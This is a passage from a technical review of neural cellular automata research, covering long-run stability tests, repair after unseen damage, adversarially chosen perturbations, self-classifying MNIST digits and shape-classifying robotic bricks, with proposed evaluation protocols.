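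Kvalsund and Stovold doubt that the second mode is just a slow return to the first, because the gecko had converged quickly when it grew from its seed. They think the grid either found a separate attractor or entered another stable motion within the original basin, but they don't decide between the two. Many attractors could coexist, because training constrains only the visible channels and so allows any hidden state that maintains the right picture.

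The difference is harmless when only the picture matters, but it matters more when a collective can be in several states. Stovold, Kvalsund and colleagues (2026), in *Visualising the Attractor Landscape of Neural Cellular Automata*, studied a gecko that switches between green and blue when it receives a signal. They erased the middle of the blue gecko at step 600 and sent no further signals. The gecko grew back complete but green, and stayed green. A test that checked only its shape would have counted this as a full recovery.

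The same researchers also tested whether the gecko returns to the same green state each time or to a new one that looks similar. They ran it for 20,000 steps with a signal every 150 steps, and used persistent homology, a method for detecting loops and holes in data with many dimensions. After 4,000 rounds of training they found one large loop, which means the gecko returns to the same state. They found no such loop after 2,000 rounds.

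### Adding an identity channel

A pattern that lasts when it grows alone may still break down next to another. Stovold (2025), in *Identity Increases Stability of Neural Cellular Automata*, tried to prevent this by adding a 17th channel. Model A had the extra channel but no constraint on it. Model B had to keep the channel at 1 in every living cell, and Model C had to copy its seed's value there. All three trained with a single gecko on an otherwise empty grid.

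Stovold then grew two geckos side by side for 1,000 steps, varying the horizontal distance between them, their vertical positions and the delay before planting the second seed, giving 560 pairs per model and 1,680 in total. Some geckos sprouted tumor-like growths. Errors varied much more in model A than in the other two at every horizontal distance except 18 cells, the largest, where the geckos hardly touched. At 9 cells, a random pair from model A had a larger error than a random pair from model B about 69 percent of the time (50 percent would mean no difference). At 6 cells, A and B did not differ significantly.

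These effects are modest and come from one trained model of each kind. The 1,680 pairs show how those three models behave, but another training run of model A might have produced a more stable one, just as two of the ten growth-only models were more stable than the rest. Kvalsund and Stovold count the study and a 2026 follow-up by Stovold among the few experimental attempts to improve stability.

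The study also exposed a weakness in the usual error measure. Some geckos, mostly in model C, moved aside when a neighbor grew into their space, although training had involved neither neighbors nor movement. They kept their shape, but their error rose because they no longer lined up with the comparison picture. Stovold argues that such a gecko is just as stable as one that stays put.

### A face that loses its eyes

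Pio‐Lopez, Hartl and Levin (2025), in *Aging as a Loss of Goal‐Directedness*, use the slow decay of a grown pattern as a model of aging. Their 16-by-16 grid of cells forms a smiley face from three cell types. An evolutionary algorithm selected the rule by its performance over 35 steps, mainly by how many cells had the right type at the end. The cells receive no input about their age. The best rule completed the face after about 20 steps and held it until step 35.

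The researchers then ran it for up to 1,500 steps. Typical faces lost one eye after 600 to 700 steps and both by about step 900. Some also lost the mouth, while the outline of the face survived. One face stayed roughly intact for much longer than the others, although they all ran the same rule.

Four kinds of gradual damage, each applied over 1,000 steps, had different effects:

| Damage | Result |
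|---|---|
| Random noise in the cell states rises from 0 to 1 | Rapid collapse at about step 380 to 400 |
| Cells lose their connections to neighbors until all are isolated | Rapid collapse at about step 500, with half the connections gone |
| The probability that a cell's update takes effect falls from 1 to 0 | Collapse at about step 800 |
| Small random changes to the rule's parameters build up | Most faces still close to the target at step 1,000 |

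Pio-Lopez and colleagues conclude that damage speeds up aging but doesn't cause it. They think a collective of cells begins to fall apart once it has reached its goal and has no new one. The experiment supports the narrower claim that a rule may well lose eyes it was under no pressure to preserve. Selection didn't cover anything after step 35, so the face is in the same position as the growth-only flowers. The rule also stays the same throughout, so it never switches from pursuing a goal to having none.

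The runs also don't show aging without noise, though the researchers claim they do. The undamaged faces received random noise of strength 0.125 at every step, which may have worn the eyes away. A useful control would be to evolve a second rule over several hundred steps, with the same noise, and see whether its faces keep their eyes.

Pio‐Lopez and colleagues also tried to restore lost features. Whenever fewer than 60 percent of the cells in an eye or mouth were correct, they set some cells back to their starting state. Resetting the whole feature helped only briefly, so they had to repeat it about every 25 steps. Resetting only the wrong cells kept most faces stable for 1,000 steps with about 5 to 15 interventions. When they also corrected cells around the eyes, 5 or 6 interventions were enough on average. The rule could evidently still rebuild an eye from a partial one, but the experimenters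 had to identify the wrong cells from the target picture, which the cells cannot access.

### A test procedure

These experiments suggest the following test for a new model.

1. Train at least ten copies with different random initializations, and test the finished rules. If all ten hold, the true failure rate could still be as high as about one in four, at 95 percent confidence.
2. Run each copy several times with different random updates, for at least 4,000 steps. Ten times the training length is too short, since the smiley face would have passed at step 350 and lost its eyes later. Zuo and colleagues took readings at steps 96, 256, 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096. A few copies should run much longer.
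3. At each reading, record the error at whatever position fits the target best, so that a pattern that has moved intact does not count as a failure. Also record the number of living cells and the largest value in any channel, including the hidden ones.
4. After the grid has settled, track the distance of its full state from an average taken over the first thousand settled steps. This can reveal a second mode behind an unchanged picture.
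5. Copy the grid, add a tiny disturbance, and run both versions with the same random updates. In Zuo and colleagues' 64-step version of this test, the average exponent was +0.023 for growth-only hearts and −0.033 for pool-trained ones. The disturbance therefore grew about 4.4 times in the growth-only hearts and shrank to 12 percent in the others. Five models with positive values still counted as retained, so a positive result calls for a longer run and is not a failure in itself.

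Slow drift appears in these readings as a change that continues in one direction after the grid has settled, whereas an oscillation moves up and down around a constant level. One of the pool-trained flowers had an error of 0.00011 at step 96 and 0.0098 at step 4,096, which is about 90 times as large but still below 0.02. Two readings cannot distinguish drift from a slow oscillation, so the readings in between matter.

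The flower rule that Zuo and colleagues saved after 1,053 rounds of training had an error of 0.0021 at step 96 and 0.0158 at step 4,096. If the error kept rising at the same average rate, it would pass 0.02 at about step 5,300, some 1,200 steps after the test ended.

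## Testing repair against damage not seen in training

A pattern that lasts for thousands of steps when left alone may still fall apart after losing some of its cells. The claim that an NCA "repairs itself" can mean three things: it repairs the kind of damage it met in training, usually erased circles; it also repairs other kinds, such as rectangular cuts or random noise; or it repairs damage even though its training included none. Repairing familiar damage shows that the training worked, but repairing unfamiliar damage is stronger evidence of self-repair because it means that the target's basin of attraction extends beyond the damaged states sampled in training.

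### The evidence from 2020

*Growing Neural Cellular Automata* tested whether models could repair damage without being trained on it. The researchers took three pool-trained models with the same settings, let each grow for 100 steps, and then cut the patterns in five ways, removing different halves or a square from the center. The models reacted very differently. The lizard pattern regrew much of what it had lost, but the patterns generally did not regrow in full.

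A pool-trained rule has learned to grow and stabilize a pattern and never to destroy it entirely, so it has some tendency to rebuild a damaged one. But its training doesn't rule out a bad reaction to damage. Mordvintsev and colleagues point out that the pattern might instead grow without limit, ignore the hole or collapse.

Models trained on erased circles did much better, and they also regrew after rectangular cuts. The evidence in both cases is animations of a few patterns, which readers have to judge by eye. The animations show that such repair can happen, but readers can't tell how often it does without an error measure or a count of failures.

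The online demo accidentally tested another disturbance. To make it run on phones, the researchers rounded the parameters and intermediate values to 8 bits, which allow only 256 levels. The models had not been trained for this, but most still worked without severe errors. In a few cases, the researchers had to pick the best of several saved versions.

### Measured recovery

The recovery measure that Spitznagel and Keuper used to compare types of perception puts a number on repair. With $E_0$ for the error before the damage, $E_1$ for the error just after it and $E_2$ for the error at a chosen later step, it is

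$$\text{Recovery} = 100\% \times \frac{E_1 - E_2}{E_1 - E_0}$$

The grid with learned 3×3 filters ended with an error of 0.128, a recovery of 59 percent. These figures imply that the damage had raised the error from 0.060 to about 0.225, and that the grid then reversed about 0.097 of that 0.165 increase.

The version of this model trained without a sample pool scored −196 percent, meaning that after the damage, its error rose further by about twice the amount the damage itself had added. This is weaker evidence that the pool teaches repair than it appears, because two other things could explain part of the result. In the paper's outline of the training procedure, damage applies only to grids drawn from the pool, so removing the pool also removes the damage training. The final measurement was also taken 300 steps after the damage, by which time a pattern trained without a pool might have decayed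 even if undamaged. Running an undamaged copy for the same 300 steps would have shown whether it did.

They also removed half of the picture. In their pictures of the emoji results, the grid with 3×3 filters regrew only partly, and the one with the richest perception regrew almost completely. For a lace-like texture, they measured recoveries of 96 and almost 100 percent. Textures are easier because the loss compares overall statistics and not individual pixels, so the cells have to make lace again but don't have to reproduce the original pattern.

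*Mixtures of Neural Cellular Automata* (Milite, Caravagna and Sottoriva, 2025) measured repair in models that had not been trained on damage. It compared the standard design with a mixture, in which each cell carries six small update networks. At each step, a seventh network reads the cell's own state and sets the odds for a random choice among the six. All cells carry the same seven networks, so they still share one rule. A second version of the mixture also feeds random noise into the update networks.

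All models learned six emojis with a sample pool. The researchers then removed a block of pixels, added noise to a share of the pixels, or removed scattered single pixels. They repeated each kind of damage 50 times in random places and measured the average squared error 100 steps later. Depending on the damage, the error averaged over the six emojis was 0.023 to 0.051 for the single rule and 0.009 to 0.024 for the plain mixture. Noise did more harm than a small hole, probably because a hole leaves the rest of the pattern intact to rebuild from.

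When the single rule failed, it often settled on a particular wrong picture. Several whales ended up cut in half or with eyes all over their bodies, and an avocado came back smaller and without its stone. These are unwanted attractors, as described in the first section. Milite and colleagues speculate that random switching between rules helps a grid escape them, and that rules with strong and weak reactions balance one another.

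However, their comparison does not isolate the effect of switching, because the mixture also has about six times as many parameters. The mixture was not always better, either. After noise damage to one emoji, the plain mixture had errors of 0.071 and 0.079, compared with 0.049 and 0.052 for the single rule. In a repeat of the experiment with small photographs, the plain mixture's average error on an airplane image missing 500 pixels was 6.56. Color values range from 0 to 1, so at least one run must have diverged.

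### When the hole gets larger

In *Texture Regenerating and Grafting Using Genome-Driven Neural Cellular Automata*, Catrina, Plajer and Băicoianu (2026) varied the size of the damaged area. They trained one rule to make several textures, each selected by a binary code in the cells' states. With pool training alone, a model of a single texture could repair itself, but a model of several textures filled its holes with patches of the wrong ones. The researchers therefore added damage training, replacing the states of all cells inside a circle with a radius of 15 to 25 cells with random values.

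Catrina and colleagues then damaged finished textures at step 100 and measured them at step 500. The perceptual error over the whole texture was 0.222 for holes of the trained size, 0.241 for radii of 25 to 35 cells, 0.278 for 35 to 45 and 0.330 for 45 to 55. They conclude that repair generalizes robustly up to a radius of 35 and becomes unreliable beyond 45, though they show one failure at 35. A local version of the same measure more than doubled, from 0.031 to 0.072, once the radius exceeded the trained range. So repair generalizes better for the texture's overall look than for its details.

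They attribute the failures to the limited distance over which cells can draw on their surroundings. A signal moving one cell per step would cross a radius of 45 cells well within the 400 steps available, so travel time alone can't be the obstacle. More likely, cells deep inside the hole settle on some texture before signals from the rim reach them. Unlike the hole in an erased lizard, this one is full of active cells with random states.

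The rule also doesn't specify where one texture should end and another begin. When the researchers damaged the border between two textures, it re-formed in the same place if the damage was small but sometimes moved if the damage was large.

In *Smart Cellular Bricks for Decentralized Shape Classification and Damage Recovery* (2025), the cells of three-dimensional shapes learned from spherical and cubic damage to predict the direction of missing material with more than 90 percent accuracy. The same system then guided regrowth from only a few seed cells, a configuration that was never included in training, although an input specified which shape to rebuild.

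### Changes chosen to do harm

Random damage can miss rare but disastrous cases. Richardson, Antal and colleagues (2023) searched for them directly in *Learning spatio-temporal patterns with Neural Cellular Automata*. Their NCA turns a picture of a space invader into a microbe and then into a rooster, which should persist. Changing one pixel of the starting picture mostly affected the nearby part of the rooster. The effect spread farther in a model with more steps between pictures, which gave signals more time to travel.

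The researchers then let an optimizer choose the change. For a starting state $s$, a change $d$ and $n$ steps of the rule, written $\Phi^n$, they defined

$$\kappa = \lVert d \rVert - \lVert \Phi^n(s+d) - \Phi^n(s) \rVert$$

The first term is the size of the change and the second is the size of its effect. A very low $\kappa$ means a small change has a large effect. The whole run is differentiable, so the method that normally adjusts the rule's parameters can adjust the starting state instead. This produced starting states that looked much like the original but destroyed the rooster at step 96. The formula covers all channels, so part of the change may have been in hidden channels.

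Searching for a high $\kappa$ gave the opposite case, a large change that left the rooster intact at step 96. But when Richardson and colleagues ran the grid for longer, this rooster deteriorated. Anyone who checked it only once, soon after the disturbance, would have counted it as a success.

These results come from one model, whose training included slight random noise but no erased regions. The changes were also made to the starting picture, so the finished rooster might withstand more. Still, the results suggest that a basin can extend far in most directions but end very close by in a few that random tests would rarely find.

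The table collects the results. Errors are comparable only within a study.

| Perturbation | In training? | Result | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half or central square erased | No damage in training | Partial regrowth, strong in the lizard, judged by eye | *Growing Neural Cellular Automata* |
| Rectangle erased | Only circles | Strong regrowth, judged by eye | *Growing Neural Cellular Automata* |
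| Circle erased from emoji | Yes | 59% to 98% recovery, depending on perception | Spitznagel and Keuper |
| Circle erased from emoji, model without pool | No | −196% recovery | Spitznagel and Keuper |
| Block of 5×5 or 10×10 removed | No | Error 0.023 or 0.030 (mixture: 0.009 or 0.015) | Milite and colleagues |
| Noise on 10% or 25% of pixels | No | Error 0.044 or 0.051 (mixture: 0.019 or 0.024) | Milite and colleagues |
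| 100 or 500 scattered pixels removed | No | Error 0.023 or 0.040 (mixture: 0.009 or 0.014) | Milite and colleagues |
| Texture randomized, radius 15 to 25 | Yes | Repaired | Catrina and colleagues |
| Texture randomized, radius 25 to 35 | Only smaller circles | Mostly repaired, details differ | Catrina and colleagues |
| Texture randomized, radius above 45 | Only smaller circles | Unreliable | Catrina and colleagues |
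| One pixel of the starting picture changed | No | Effect mostly local | Richardson and colleagues |
| Small optimized change of the starting state | No | Final picture destroyed | Richardson and colleagues |

None of these studies measured the difference in repair between pool-only and damage-trained copies of the same model on the same unfamiliar damage. The animations from 2020 suggest that damage training helps a great deal with such damage.

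### What happens inside during repair

Masumori and colleagues examined how their eight lizard models repair erased circles, a kind of damage the models had seen in training. The researchers erased a circle with a radius of 5 cells from each lizard, which had about 500 living cells, and followed every cell's state.

Cells far from the wound also changed. The change generally shrank with distance, but some cells at middle distances changed as much as cells closer to the wound, or more. In some of these cells, the change peaked only after a delay, which Masumori and colleagues interpret as part of the recovery rather than the initial shock spreading. The lizard visibly regrew within a few dozen steps, but the state of the whole grid took hundreds of steps to return to its usual range.

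To test whether distant cells contribute to the repair, the researchers let all cells within a circle around the wound update freely. Outside the circle, they blocked every update whose average size across the channels was 0.01 or less. Most updates in an undamaged lizard are that small, but damage often causes larger ones, which were not blocked. The researchers varied the circle's radius from 5 to 20 cells, with ten trials per model, and measured the error inside the wound.

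Repair was significantly worse at every radius up to 13, but not at 14. A circle of radius 14 left about 74 percent of the living cells free, and Masumori and colleagues conclude that repair involves most of the organism.

That conclusion depends on the size of the lizard. A radius of 14 reaches only 9 cells beyond the edge of the wound, but it covers three quarters of the lizard because the lizard is small. Testing a pattern ten times as large would show whether the same 9 cells are enough or whether repair again needs most of the body. With eight models, the loss of statistical significance at radius 14 also doesn't prove that the effect is zero there. The block stops slow corrections as well as idle fluctuations, so the experiment shows that small updates help repair, but not that the fluctuations themselves do.

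The researchers also disturbed each cell separately to find which were most vulnerable. The remaining error correlated more strongly with the overall size of the numbers in a cell's state (0.64, or about 41 percent of the variation) than with how much the cell normally fluctuated (0.33, or about 11 percent). The cells that fluctuated most were therefore not usually the most vulnerable.

A further analysis used transfer entropy, which measures how much a neighbor's present state helps to predict a cell's next state when the cell's own present state is already known:

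$$TE_{X\to Y} = \sum p(y_{t+1}, y_t, x_t)\,\log\frac{p(y_{t+1}\mid y_t, x_t)}{p(y_{t+1}\mid y_t)}$$

Here $x$ is the neighbor's state and $y$ is the cell's own. If the neighbor's state adds no information, the two probabilities are equal and the logarithm is zero. Comparing the values in both directions gives each cell an arrow that points in the direction most of its information goes.

In undamaged lizards, the arrows mostly pointed away from a few continually changing spots near edges and protrusions. During the first 20 steps after damage, a ring formed around the wound. The arrows within the ring pointed toward the wound, and those beyond it pointed outward. Masumori and colleagues interpret this as local correction combined with a signal to the rest of the body. They found the same general pattern in a butterfly, a fish and a dinosaur.

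They don't treat the arrows as proof of cause and effect. Adjacent cells read overlapping neighborhoods, so a third cell can influence both and make one seem to inform the other. The method also sorts the continuous states into 8 bins. Using 4 or 16 instead changed the size of the values but not the overall pattern of the arrows.

The last analysis measured how a cell's inputs (the horizontal slope, the vertical slope and the cell's own state) combine to predict its next change. At rest, most of the information came from the inputs taken together (synergy). During recovery, synergy fell and more of the information was present in each input separately (redundancy). Masumori and colleagues suggest that redundancy makes repair more tolerant of errors. But a wound also causes large changes in all the inputs at once, which could raise redundancy without helping the repair.

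### A protocol for unfamiliar damage

Masumori and colleagues say they did not test their models against scattered noise, damage to only some channels, or wounds in several places. A fair test of repair should include these kinds of damage, along with controls that the studies above lacked.

1. Before training, divide the kinds of damage into a training set and a held-out set. Erased circles up to a certain size can go into training. Rectangles, larger circles, half cuts, scattered losses, noise and several wounds at once stay out. Train one group of models with a pool alone and another with a pool and the circles, then give both groups every test.
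2. Damage the hidden channels separately. Set them to zero or shuffle them among the cells of a region, and leave color and alpha as they are. The picture is unchanged at first, so $E_0$ equals $E_1$ and the recovery formula would divide by zero. Record the largest error over the next few hundred steps and the final error instead.
3. Repeat the damage. Masumori and colleagues erased a circle every 500 steps, 100 times in a row, to collect data on information flow. The same schedule can reveal whether the hundredth repair is as good as the first. A second series with only 50 steps between wounds would strike while the picture looks whole but the hidden state is still recovering.
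4. Run an undamaged copy of every grid for the same number of steps, with the same random updates, to separate failed repair from ordinary decay. Compare the full states too, since Kvalsund and Stovold's geckos sometimes regrew intact but settled into a second mode.
5. Fix the recovery threshold and the times of measurement in advance. In the experiments by Milite and colleagues, the error often rose after the damage before it fell, so a very early reading would reject successful repairs. A late reading is also necessary to catch patterns like the rooster that deteriorated.
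6. Report the share of trials that pass for each model and each kind of damage. An average can hide a single diverged run or consist mostly of it. Even 50 successes in 50 trials leave room for a failure rate of about 6 percent, at 95 percent confidence.
7. Search for the smallest change to the finished pattern that makes it fail, and compare it with random changes of the same size.

The choice of error threshold can decide the result of a repair test. Milite and colleagues report an average error for each of 36 combinations of emoji and damage. With a threshold of 0.02, the single rule passes in 7 combinations and the plain mixture in 31. With a threshold of 0.03, the single rule passes in 24 and the mixture in 34. A researcher who chose the threshold after seeing the errors could present the single rule as a failure or as a fairly robust design.

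## Measuring agreement when cells classify their own shape

Repair tests compare a grid with a target picture, while agreement tests check whether all cells give the same answer and whether that answer is right. Randazzo, Mordvintsev, Niklasson and colleagues (2020) designed a task that tests both in *Self-classifying MNIST Digits*. The living cells fill the shape of a handwritten digit, and each must output the digit they form together.

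### The digit task

The shapes are handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images. A cell is alive if its pixel value is above 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the other cells take no part in the computation. The shape is complete from the start, so nothing grows. A cell can read its immediate neighbors and detect a missing one, but it has no information about its position in the grid. It does have fixed up, down, left and right directions, without which a 6 could be confused with a 9.

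Each cell stores 20 numbers. One is the value of its pixel, which the update rule can read but not change. The rule can change the other 19, of which nine are hidden channels and ten are outputs, one for each digit from 0 to 9. The cell's label is the digit with the highest output. The rule learns its own 3×3 filters, which worked better here than fixed Sobel filters, and has fewer than 25,000 parameters.

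Training uses a sample pool, as for growing patterns, but changes the digit instead of erasing a circle of cells as damage training does. The program takes a grid that has already run on one digit and picks a new one. It clears every cell outside the overlap between the two shapes, then marks the new shape's remaining cells as alive. Cells in the overlap keep their states, so they start with the old label and must change it. The program computes the loss after 20 steps.

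Without swaps, a rule could send one wave of signals from the edge of the digit inward and back out, then stop signaling. It would label a fixed digit correctly but would not react if someone turned a 6 into an 8. Swapping the digit forces the cells to keep exchanging signals after they agree.

### Cell accuracy and total agreement

The first measure was cell accuracy, the average percentage of cells with the correct label. The scores were good, but animations showed some cells flickering between labels in digits where most cells were correct. The researchers therefore added total agreement, the share of samples in which every cell gives the same label.

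Suppose a digit has 100 living cells and 3 of them are wrong. Its cell accuracy is 97 percent, but it does not count toward total agreement. Across ten digits of this size, 30 wrong cells spread evenly would give 97 percent accuracy and 0 percent agreement. If all 30 were in one digit, accuracy would still be 97 percent, but agreement would be 90 percent.

A digit counts as being in total agreement even if all its cells output the same wrong label, such as 1 for a 7. The most useful figure would be the share of digits whose cells are all correct, and the two published measures set limits on it. The best model had 95.3 percent accuracy and 88.1 percent agreement at step 200. If the researchers averaged accuracy digit by digit, the 11.9 percent of digits without agreement can contribute at most 11.9 points to the accuracy, so at least 83.4 percent of digits must have had all their cells correct.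 The last column of the table gives the possible range of this share for each model.

| Training | Accuracy at step 200 | Highest agreement | Agreement at step 200 | Digits with all cells right at step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy loss | 95.3% | 77.9% (step 80) | 66.2% | 61.5% to 66.2% |
| Squared loss | 94.7% | 85.5% (step 175) | 85.2% | 79.9% to 85.2% |
| Squared loss with noise | 95.3% | 88.2% (step 190) | 88.1% | 83.4% to 88.1% |

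The first and third models have the same accuracy at step 200, but their agreement differs by almost 22 points. Accuracy also barely reflects the first model's decline over time. Between steps 80 and 200, its accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, from 96.2 to 95.3 percent, while its agreement fell by 11.7 points.

### Why the labels drifted

The first model used cross-entropy, the usual loss for training a network to choose among labels. If $z_k$ is a cell's output for digit *k* and *y* is the correct digit, the loss for that cell is

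$$L_{\text{CE}} = -\log\frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

With a correct output of 5 and nine other outputs of 0, the loss is about 0.059. Raising the correct output to 10 reduces the loss to about 0.0004. Any further increase lowers the loss again but never to zero, so training keeps pushing the correct output higher.

Cross-entropy also doesn't hold cells' outputs to a common scale. The loss depends only on the differences between a cell's ten outputs, so adding 100 to all of them leaves it unchanged. Two neighboring cells can therefore agree on a label while their outputs are far apart, and a third cell that reads both has to disregard the gap.

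Measurements inside the grid fit this explanation. The cell state values kept growing throughout the run, and the updates stayed about the same size when they should have shrunk toward zero. The researchers theorize that growing outputs pushed the hidden channels to large values too, so the cells kept sending one another ever larger signals after they had agreed.

Their remedy was the squared loss, with a target of 1 for the correct output and 0 for the others:

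$$L_2 = \sum_k (z_k - t_k)^2$$

Here $t_k$ is the target for digit *k*. An output of 5 for the correct digit now adds (5 − 1)² = 16 to the loss, so overshooting is penalized as much as falling short by the same amount. A cell that has reached its target can stop changing. With this loss, the states leveled off and the updates quickly became small. The researchers then added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every update during training, which raised agreement by a further 2.9 points. The published figures don't include the spread between training runs, so part of this gain may be due to chance.

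The squared loss both limits the outputs and gives them a common scale, so the comparison doesn't show which change stopped the drift. Training with cross-entropy and a penalty on large outputs would help separate the two effects.

### Digits and photographs in 2026

Spitznagel and Keuper repeated the digit task with a 23,000-parameter rule and swapped the digit after 150 steps. Cell accuracy just before the swap was 97.8 percent with cross-entropy and 97.0 percent with squared loss. At step 449, about 300 steps after the swap, it was 96.4 percent for both. Cell accuracy was therefore no lower with cross-entropy at either point, but these results do not measure agreement, which fell in the 2020 experiment while cell accuracy barely changed.

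They also tried CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes such as airplanes and trucks. To classify a photograph, they averaged each output over the whole grid and chose the class with the highest average. No cell could do this central averaging, and it can give the right answer even if many cells disagree.

| Perception | Accuracy at steps 32 to 64 | Accuracy at step 300 |
|---|---|---|
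| Learned 3×3 filters | 43.8% | 8.1% |
| Learned 3×3 filters, trained with a sample pool | 41.1% | 46.1% |
| Wider perception with an extra layer | 73.0% | 54.4% |

Random guessing would give 10 percent, so by step 300 the first model was no better than chance. The pool prevented this, much as it keeps a grown flower from decaying. Wider perception raised accuracy more at first, but accuracy then fell by almost 19 points by step 300. Even 73 percent is low for this collection, since the best ordinary networks reach up to 99.5 percent. Photographs are harder partly because a cell's surroundings give weaker clues. A short piece of pen stroke narrows down the digit, whereas a patch of blue could belong to a picture of an airplane or a ship.

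### Shapes without a clear label

The 2020 collective handled many hand-drawn digits in its online demo, including stretched ones and ones with thicker strokes. It failed on some unusual ways of writing 1 and 9, where the cells often oscillated between two labels. An ordinary image classifier cannot fail in this way because it gives one answer and stops.

The researchers also joined two digits into a single shape. In a 3 joined to a 5, the label 3 mostly won. In an 8 joined to a 9, the labels oscillated, and parts of each digit had the correct label. A 6 joined to a 9 oscillated too, but the cells of the 6 gave the label 4. These shapes have no single right label, and the training set contained nothing like them. Total agreement would count the oscillating shapes as failures, although a split between 8 and 9 describes an 8 joined to a 9 better than a unanimous 8 would.

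Kvalsund and Stovold note that the researchers identified these oscillations by eye and treated oscillation as a sign of failure and a fixed point as normal. Since all three of Kvalsund and Stovold's settled geckos kept moving slightly, a digit with a steady label may also be oscillating, but too slightly to change which output is highest.

Cells can also disagree because a digit is in separate pieces. Signals pass only through living cells, so if a writer lifted the pen and left a gap in a 5, the cells on each side get no information from the other and have to label their own piece as if it were the whole shape. Most MNIST digits are connected, but the researchers left the disconnected ones in the data, so no rule could have eliminated all the disagreement.

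### What the hidden channels carry

Cells on opposite sides of a digit can agree only if the hidden channels or the outputs carry information about its shape from one side to the other. Guichard and Nichele (2026), in *Neural Cellular Automata Learn General Features in their Hidden Channels*, studied this in a smaller model with one pixel channel, ten outputs, five hidden channels and about 9,800 parameters. In the examples they show, one hidden channel responded to edges and another to places where strokes cross. Both channels responded to the same features in a 4 shrunk to half its size.

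They also tracked how much each channel varied across the grid. For a channel with values $x_i$ in *n* cells and an average of $\mu$, this variance is

$$V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - \mu)^2$$

A channel's variance is 0 if every cell has the same value, and 0.25 if half the cells are at 1 and the other half are at 0. The variance rose quickly and then leveled off in the hidden channels, but stayed near zero in the outputs. Guichard and Nichele conclude that the hidden channels absorb the detail of the shape, so the outputs can agree. The variances are consistent with that explanation but can't establish it alone, since outputs stuck at zero would also have no variance.

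A second analysis compared the hidden channels in pairs, using a similarity measure that runs from −1 for opposite patterns to 1 for identical ones. The average over all pairs approached zero, which Guichard and Nichele take as proof that each channel has a separate role. But an average can also reach zero when some pairs are strongly alike and others strongly opposed, so the values for individual pairs matter more here.

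The transfer experiments give stronger evidence that the hidden channels hold useful information. Guichard and Nichele ran a trained "teacher" model on a digit, then copied the values of its five hidden channels into those of an untrained "student" at step 0, together with the same digit. The student received none of the teacher's parameters and then trained on 1 to 100 examples of each digit.

Without a teacher, the model needed about 4 examples per digit to reach 80 percent accuracy, compared with 10 or 11 for other networks with the same number of parameters. Most of those networks also used much less computation, because they don't run for many steps. When the student received the teacher's hidden channels only during the first half of training and had to build its own during the test, it needed between 3 and 4 examples. When it received them throughout training and testing, it did far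 better than all the other models. This last result doesn't really show learning from a few examples, because the teacher had trained on the full MNIST training set.

In the most interesting version, the teacher had trained only on the digits 0 to 5. Its hidden channels still helped a student label all ten digits, which suggests that they describe strokes and crossings and are not just templates of particular digits. But only the teacher had never seen the digits 6 to 9, since the student trained on labeled examples of them. A separate score for those four digits would help show how far the transfer reaches. A control using a teacher with random parameters would also help, because even an untrained grid mixes information from neighboring pixels in ways that a student might use.

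Hidden channels are sometimes harder to interpret. *MetaLearnNCA* (2026) describes a system of two interacting grids, one of which supplies a "program" for the other. On MNIST, the hidden channels of the grid that labeled the digits looked chaotic, but individual program channels responded to particular spots or shapes.

### Bricks that identify their own shape

Physical modules can run the same kind of rule. *Physical Neural Cellular Automata for 2D Shape Classification* (Walker, Palm and colleagues, 2022) applied it to flat modular robots that classify the shape they form. *Smart Cellular Bricks for Decentralized Shape Classification and Damage Recovery* (Moreno, Faina and colleagues) extends it to three dimensions. *Nature Communications* published a later version of that study in 2026.

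Each brick is a small cube with a microcontroller, a colored light that shows its current label, and a connector on each face. It exchanges signals only with the bricks attached to it. Its state consists of 28 numbers: one that marks it as alive, 20 hidden channels, and one output for each of seven classes (planes, chairs, cars, tables, houses, guitars and boats).

Moreno and colleagues trained the rule in simulation on 487 shapes of 16 to 562 cubes. Its accuracy on these same shapes was 98.97 percent, which does not show how well it handles new ones. The average also gives little weight to the weakest class, houses, which had 85 percent accuracy but only six examples. If every class counted equally, the average would be about 97 percent.

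The researchers then copied the rule to real bricks and built a plane, a boat, a guitar of 26 bricks and a table of 197. They ran each shape three times, and every brick reached the correct label in all 12 runs. In the sequence shown for each shape, this took at most 23 update cycles, or about 70 seconds, and the bricks kept the label until the test ended at cycle 60. Sabine Hauert, a swarm robotics researcher who was not involved, called it "remarkable" that bricks could infer the overall shape from local information, as Hutson reported in *These smart bricks know what object they make up* (September 2026).

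The real bricks updated every cycle instead of skipping some at random, so the repeated runs mainly tested the communication between them. The rule was also trained with cross-entropy, and it limits each change to a value between −1 and 1, which slows any growth in the outputs but does not stop it. A much longer run would show whether the bricks' labels drift like those of the first digit model.

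Moreno and colleagues also tried four altered shapes in hardware. The bricks correctly labeled a table with five short legs in random places, a boat with its bridge off center, and a smaller plane, but they labeled a smaller table as a chair. In one full-size chair, the bricks in the backrest first gave the label "table", and the correct label took over as a pattern developed from back to front in the hidden channels. The researchers think the bricks use signals from the backrest to tell the two classes apart. A small shape has fewer bricks to form such a pattern, which may explain the mistake.

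To test fault tolerance, researchers silenced 5, 10 or 15 percent of the bricks in a shape, so that those bricks neither sent nor received anything, and ran five trials at each level. The plane and the boat lost little accuracy even at 15 percent. The guitar was much more fragile, because one silent brick in its neck can stop the two sides from communicating, just as a gap does in a handwritten 5. The number of faults a collective can tolerate therefore depends on its shape as well as its rule. Silent bricks only withhold information, unlike the corrupted cells trained to mislead the digit collective.

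The published version combines classification with damage detection. According to Sakana AI's *Smart Cellular Bricks*, an account by one of the laboratories involved, a rule trained on both tasks classified shapes with 98.9 percent accuracy and detected the direction of missing neighbors with 94.8 percent accuracy. Simulations with more than 18,000 cubes also worked, but larger and more complex shapes needed larger models.

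Regrowth from a few cells was much more accurate with a larger hidden state. In the 2025 version, increasing the state from 20 numbers to 128 raised recovery accuracy from 0.48 to 0.91 for planes and from 0.23 to 0.67 for guitars. These experiments ran in simulation because the real bricks can't move or attach new ones.

### Learned agreement and guaranteed consensus

Computer scientists define agreement more strictly. A consensus protocol lets separate computers settle on one value. The usual definition requires that no two working computers decide on different values, that some computer proposed the chosen value, and that every working computer eventually decides. Designers prove that a protocol meets these conditions under stated assumptions, for instance that fewer than half of the computers crash.

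The digit collective has no such proof, and at step 200 even the best model's cells disagreed on about 12 percent of test digits. Its task also differs because no cell proposes a label at the start. The cells have to work out the label from the shape, and they can agree on a wrong one. They also never commit to a final label, so the collective can follow a swapped digit but can also lose a correct agreement.

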